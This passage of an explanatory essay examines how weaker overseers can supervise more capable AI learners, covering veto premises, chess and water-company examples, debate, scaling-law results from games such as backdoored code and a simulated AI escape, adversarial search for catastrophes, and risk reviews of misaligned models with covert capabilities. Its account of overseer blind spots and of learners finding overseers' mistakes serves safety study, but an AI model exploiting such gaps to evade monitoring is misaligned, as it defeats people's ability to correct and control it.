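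Delayed execution works when an action can wait. If a deletion takes effect only after 24 hours, the overseer has a day to cancel it rather than seconds. Something still has to draw the overseer's attention to the deletion during that day, or the delay will only postpone the damage.

None of these measures can recall a secret once it has left the company. Anthropic puts leaking a company's entire source code at the top of its harm scale, and auto mode is designed never to approve certain actions, including sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants such an action has to run it personally or leave auto mode.

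Cars have even fewer ways to undo a mistake. For a driverless taxi, the nearest equivalent is to stop and wait, which kept the car in Austin safe until it received the wrong answer. Waiting can also cause problems, as the blackout showed, and a car about to leave its lane at highway speed can't stop and wait.

### Dangers that nobody has recognized yet

The experiments measure how well people and classifiers catch dangers that someone had already identified. Nkusi and colleagues chose the construction barrier, and Anthropic chose the dangerous commands for its testers. Even the 52 real actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward. Any harmful action that nobody noticed is missing from the count, so the true miss rate could be higher than 17%.

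Operating records cover more situations but have a similar gap. In its letter to Markey, Waymo reported 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas over its first 127 million driverless miles. That is strong evidence about the conditions its cars have met so far, but it doesn't separate the remote assistants' contribution from the car's, and it can't show how either would handle something new.

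The blackout is the closest thing in these records to such a test. Waymo's cars could already recognize dark traffic lights, and its assistants could confirm that it was safe to proceed, but the company had not prepared for hundreds of cars needing that confirmation on the same evening.

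## When the learner is more capable than the overseer

Remote assistants and users of coding agents mostly oversee decisions that they could have made themselves. Overseeing a learner that is better at the task is harder, and the hope that it can work depends on four premises:

1. Vetoing a disaster takes less skill than finding the best action.
2. The overseer can recognize the danger before the learner acts.
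3. The overseer has a safe action to substitute.
4. The learner's proposals do not cluster around the overseer's blind spots.

If all four hold, a mediocre overseer can supervise a brilliant learner, much as a building inspector can reject an unsafe staircase without being able to design the building.

### Judging a grandmaster's moves

Elo ratings measure differences in skill between chess players. A player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)), where D is how many points higher the opponent is rated. A player rated 400 points below the opponent has an expected score of about 9%. A novice rated 1,000 would score about 0.01% against a grandmaster rated 2,600.

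Suppose the novice instead sits beside the grandmaster and may veto any move that loses the game. The novice can see when a pawn can take the queen. But grandmasters rarely lose a queen by accident, and one who gives it up has usually seen a win, so the novice's vetoes would mostly stop good moves. The grandmaster's real mistakes are quiet moves that lose the game twenty moves later, and the novice can't tell them from good moves. As a learner improves, it first stops making the mistakes its overseer could have caught.

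The third premise also fails in chess, because a player can't pass. In some positions every legal move but one loses, and a novice who vetoes that move has to replace it with a losing one. By contrast, the overseer in Pong could always move the paddle up, and a driverless taxi can usually stop. But halfway through a surgical operation, stopping may be as dangerous as continuing, and only a surgeon can find a safe alternative.

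The first premise is most plausible where the overseer can check a result without knowing how anyone reached it. The advisor in Kosoy's code example can do this, and a pharmacist can reject a lethal dose without being able to choose the best treatment. In both cases the overseer understands the harm in advance and has a simple test for it.

### A reactor the overseer cannot read

Sometimes the overseer can't tell what an action will do. In an online discussion of Kosoy's research agenda, a reader asked why anyone should assume an advisor can avoid catastrophic actions, since judging an action may require understanding the learner's model of the world. Kosoy replied that an advisor who acts sanely alone may not do so when sharing control with an AI. Even if the learner behaved exactly like the advisor, the advisor wouldn't see the reasoning behind its actions, and so couldn't continue the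 same plan after taking over halfway.

Kosoy suggested that the advisor keep a diary, writing down as much as possible of the reasoning behind each action, and that the diary count as part of the environment. A learner that models what its advisor would do then has to keep the diary too.

The reader answered with a harder case, in which the learner is carrying out a plan to build a nuclear reactor and the advisor doesn't understand how reactors work. The learner could write the plan in the diary first, but the reader thought this was essentially the same as transparency. Kosoy agreed that it could be called that, but argued that transparency wouldn't require a separate technique, because the advisor would not build a reactor without seeing an explanation of reactors, so the learner wouldn't either.

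Kosoy's support test, which lets the learner take only actions that the advisor might take, would enforce this. If the diary contains no explanation, the advisor would never start building, so the learner is not allowed to either. Writing the explanation is also an action, so the learner can write it only if there is some chance that the advisor would. Kosoy described the learner as emulating a "best case" version of the advisor. The learner therefore cannot produce a design that the advisor could not have produced even at their best.

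The advisor must also be sane in every state, including one where the diary contains a convincing explanation of a reactor that will melt down. Classifying such states as corrupted doesn't remove the difficulty, because the advisor must then never take a step that could lead to one. Kosoy presented the diary as an idea that still needed formal analysis.

### Harm that no single step causes

An overseer who understands every step may still not foresee their combined effect. Suppose an agent is cutting costs for a town's water company. In March it lets the reservoir run lower, in June it postpones the repair of a spare pump, and in September it closes the pipe to a neighboring town. Any one of these decisions alone would leave two protections in place, but together they leave the hospital without water in a dry October.

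The overseer should veto the September request, which on its own looks as harmless as the other two. To tell them apart, the overseer has to track the whole water system, which is much of the work the company wanted the agent to do.

Risk can also build up through many small decisions. If each day's decision adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of a disaster, an overseer who blocks only decisions that add more than one point never blocks anything. After 200 days, the risk is 20%. Limiting the total risk would help, as it did for the robot that could safely take one risky shortcut but not two. But an overseer who underestimates each day's risk by 0.1 points, an error too small to notice, will think the total is still zero.

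Christiano divides alignment into a low-stakes and a high-stakes part. When stakes are low, no single action can do much harm, so the designer can accept some mistakes and keep retraining the learner on them. The high-stakes part is preventing single actions that would be catastrophic. A disaster with a hundred harmless preconditions fits neither part well, because no single action looks catastrophic and retraining comes too late once all the preconditions are in place. The designer could count each precondition as a small harm, but would have to know what the preconditions are.

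A shield could prevent the water shortage, but only if its model included the pump, the pipe and the possibility of a dry autumn.

### When the search finds the overseer's mistakes

The fourth premise depends on how the learner arrives at its proposals. Suppose an overseer wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 disastrous plans, and disastrous plans earn more reward than safe ones because the reward doesn't count the damage. A learner that considers 20 plans, one of them disastrous, has a 0.1% chance of finding a disastrous plan that the overseer would accept.

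A more capable learner might consider 100,000 plans, 5,000 of them disastrous. On average, the overseer would accept five of those, and the chance of accepting at least one is over 99%. If training leads the learner to the highest-reward plan that the overseer accepts, disaster is almost certain, even though the overseer is as good as before. The learner doesn't need to intend to deceive anyone. The Road Runner learner found the Blocker's mistakes in much the same way.

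The premise can hold with a better reward. If disastrous plans earn less than safe ones, a wider search leads the learner away from them, and the overseer's mistakes matter much less. A veto is therefore more dependable as a backup for a roughly correct reward than as a remedy for a wrong one. But designers often want an overseer precisely when they can't write down everything the reward should include.

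### How far the guarantees reach

The theorems about partial oversight differ in how far they let a learner surpass its overseer. The learner in Kosoy's theorem can far outperform a mediocre advisor, but the advisor must be sane in every state, including those that only the learner is skilled enough to reach, because the learner could go to such a state and then delegate to the advisor. Nobody can check beforehand how well people judge situations they never reach on their own.

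Plaut and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by promising only that the learner will match its mentor's performance. If the mentor would almost never stand in front of a half-built reactor, the learner rarely will either. This limit keeps the learner in situations where the mentor's judgment is useful.

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent can also surpass its mentor. It eventually does at least as well as any mentor it still considers possible would do in any world it still considers possible.

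But a capable agent gives up more than a mediocre one by avoiding unprecedented events. An agent that knows only what its mentor knows loses little by avoiding them. If an agent could design a new kind of reactor, it would have to leave building the first one to its mentor, who may not know how.

A shield's guarantee holds for a learner of any ability, but the more ways a learner has to affect the world, the more the shield's designer must foresee.

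### Giving the overseer better help

The most direct remedy is a more capable overseer. Christiano wrote in 2016 that a human could oversee weak AI systems, but that a powerful one might take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a human. The overseer should then be a team of humans and AI that is more competent than the learner. The team also needs a way to get the information the learner has about its own actions. The difficulty then is building a team that is both this competent and trustworthy.

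One proposal is iterated distillation and amplification, which *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) summarizes. A human divides a hard task into easier pieces for weaker AIs, and together they can do more than the human could alone. Training then transfers this competence to a single stronger AI, which helps the human in the next round. Proponents hope that everything the stronger AI does can be traced back to human supervision. However, this approach may miss problems that arise only when the pieces are combined. At the water company, a team that considers the reservoir, the pump and the pipe separately may approve all three decisions unless somebody also checks the combination.

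Another proposal is debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides of a question and a human picks the winner. Under idealized assumptions, such debates provably favor the truth even if one side is much stronger than the other.

Experiments have had mixed results. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites work from 2022 in which humans and AI together answered questions better than either did alone, and other work in which the benefit depended heavily on the task. According to *The Oversight Game*, Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that weak language models can judge stronger ones in some settings, but not when the gap in capability is too large.

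Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured the effect of the capability gap. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent, and gave each model an Elo rating for each role. They compared these with the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer.

They also studied chains of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. The chain works only if every link works. Suppose the final system is 400 points stronger than the first overseer and the game favors neither role. Direct oversight then works 9% of the time. With an intermediate model halfway between them, each link works 24% of the time, so the whole chain works only 6% of the time. If the game instead gives overseers a 400-point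 advantage at equal ability, direct oversight works 50% of the time and the two-link chain 58%. A chain therefore helps only if the task favors the overseer.

These are their estimates for the four games when the final system is 400 general points above the first overseer:

| Game | The overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player in a group is hostile | 13.5% |
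| Backdoor Code | Detect a deliberate flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a fictional AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The chances fall further for stronger systems. Even the result for debate is weak, since guessing between two sides would be right half the time. The lowest two results are close to the 9% that a chess player scores against an opponent rated 400 points higher. The scales differ, but one would hardly expect these results if vetoing were much easier than acting.

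The trends within the games are more encouraging. In debate and in the wargames, more capable models were better overseers but hardly better opponents. In the programming game, opponents gained more from general ability, mainly because stronger models more often produced a flaw that worked. They were no better at getting a working flaw past the overseer.

All four games are much simpler than real oversight, and the models are now old. Engels and colleagues note that their flaws were often obvious to humans, that playing an escape game differs from actually escaping, and that their form of debate assumes the debaters argue against each other. So the percentages are a poor forecast for any particular system. The Elo formula can still be used to estimate how large an advantage an overseer needs. To fail only once in 100,000 games, the overseer must be about 2,000 points better at the game than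 its opponent. For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite a US requirement that aircraft have fewer than one fatality per 100,000 hours.

Other methods compensate for a weak overseer by making the system more cautious. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a protocol with formal guarantees for agents that act over many steps. It combines earlier methods for conservative agents with conformal techniques, which use past cases to set a threshold that keeps errors below a chosen rate. Such guarantees usually require new cases to resemble past ones, but a learner that keeps improving tends to produce different ones.

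Practice is further behind. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production. It also found no research on how humans could oversee very large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments that automated research produces. Companies do use methods on running agents that are meant to work even if the model is uncooperative, but nobody has yet demonstrated a complete argument that these methods make a powerful and possibly misaligned model safe to deploy.

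### Searching for catastrophes in advance

Christiano also proposed looking for catastrophic behavior on invented inputs before the learner is given real ones. Before each episode, the designer runs the learner in every possible environment and has the judge examine the transcripts. If the judge finds a catastrophic transcript, the designer adds it to the training data with a reward of −1 and repeats the search. Once the search finds none, the learner may act in the real world.

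This improves on a live veto because the judge can take as long as necessary and the catastrophes harm nobody. Christiano argued that the process must end, because the learner learns something from each catastrophic transcript and a competent learner needs only a limited number of them.

There are too many possible environments to search them all. If the learner can observe one of two things at each of 100 steps, there are about 10³⁰ possible sequences of observations. Christiano therefore suggested replacing the exhaustive search with a second AI, the adversary, which acts as the environment and earns a reward for every catastrophe it provokes. The hope is that if the adversary fails in many attempts, the real environment won't provoke a catastrophe either. He wrote that this approach has serious problems and would not work on its own, but might work in combination with others.

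One problem is that two learners gain little from a contest that one of them always wins. Another is that some situations are easy to recognize when they occur but impossible to produce beforehand. A tester can't supply next year's news, for example. Christiano has considered a relaxed version in which the adversary only has to describe such a situation, and the learner loses a point if it would behave badly there. Somebody then has to work out how the learner would behave on an input that doesn't exist, which requires understanding the learner's internal workings.

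For a more capable learner, the judge is again the weak point, because the search removes only catastrophes the judge can recognize. Christiano warned that repeatedly training against the failures people can understand might leave exactly the ones they can't. In his view, designers who aren't very confident in their methods should treat a failure found by the search as a near miss and seriously rework the project, instead of training the failure away and continuing.

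He was more hopeful about detecting malign failures, in which a model uses its intelligence to do something actively bad. Training makes a model intelligent only in the kinds of situation it trains on, so a malign failure should rely on processes that also run during training, where somebody could look for them. A reader of the 2016 proposal doubted that the search was needed, arguing that even a not very capable agent that accepts correction would know enough to avoid catastrophes in practice. That may be true of obvious disasters, but being willing to accept correction won't help an agent avoid the water shortage if it doesn't foresee it.

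### Limiting the learner's capability

The remaining remedy is to keep the learner from becoming too capable to oversee. Much of the safety argument for today's leading models already depends on their limited capability, although developers didn't choose it for that purpose.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk that misaligned models, meaning models with harmful aims or tendencies, cause a catastrophe. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In its claims about safeguards, it describes irreversible harm from known misalignment during internal use as "likely to be mitigated", but harm from unknown misalignment that pervades a model's behavior as only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

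The evaluation group METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

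If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, the absence of a catastrophe so far is mostly evidence about the models and little evidence about the people and programs overseeing them. The same oversight could fail with a more capable model. In March, METR (2026) had judged the risk from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to be very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. A developer deciding whether to start using a new model can't have such a record yet.

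The margin seems to be shrinking. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" between its first and second reports. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

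A developer who relies on a model's limited capability has to know when the model is nearing that limit, which is becoming harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Anthropic's report lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

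Developers could set a limit deliberately. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety, and that some researchers and industry leaders want to slow AI development soon. But she worries that the science isn't ready for plans to have outsiders verify such commitments. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and good results on a developer's alignment tests may mean only that training taught the model to do well on them.

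Limiting the learner's capability also means giving up work that only a more capable learner could do, and competitors who don't accept the limit may do that work anyway. But the limit makes the overseer's task easier in a way that none of the other remedies can, because a learner only slightly ahead of its overseer still makes some mistakes that the overseer can see.
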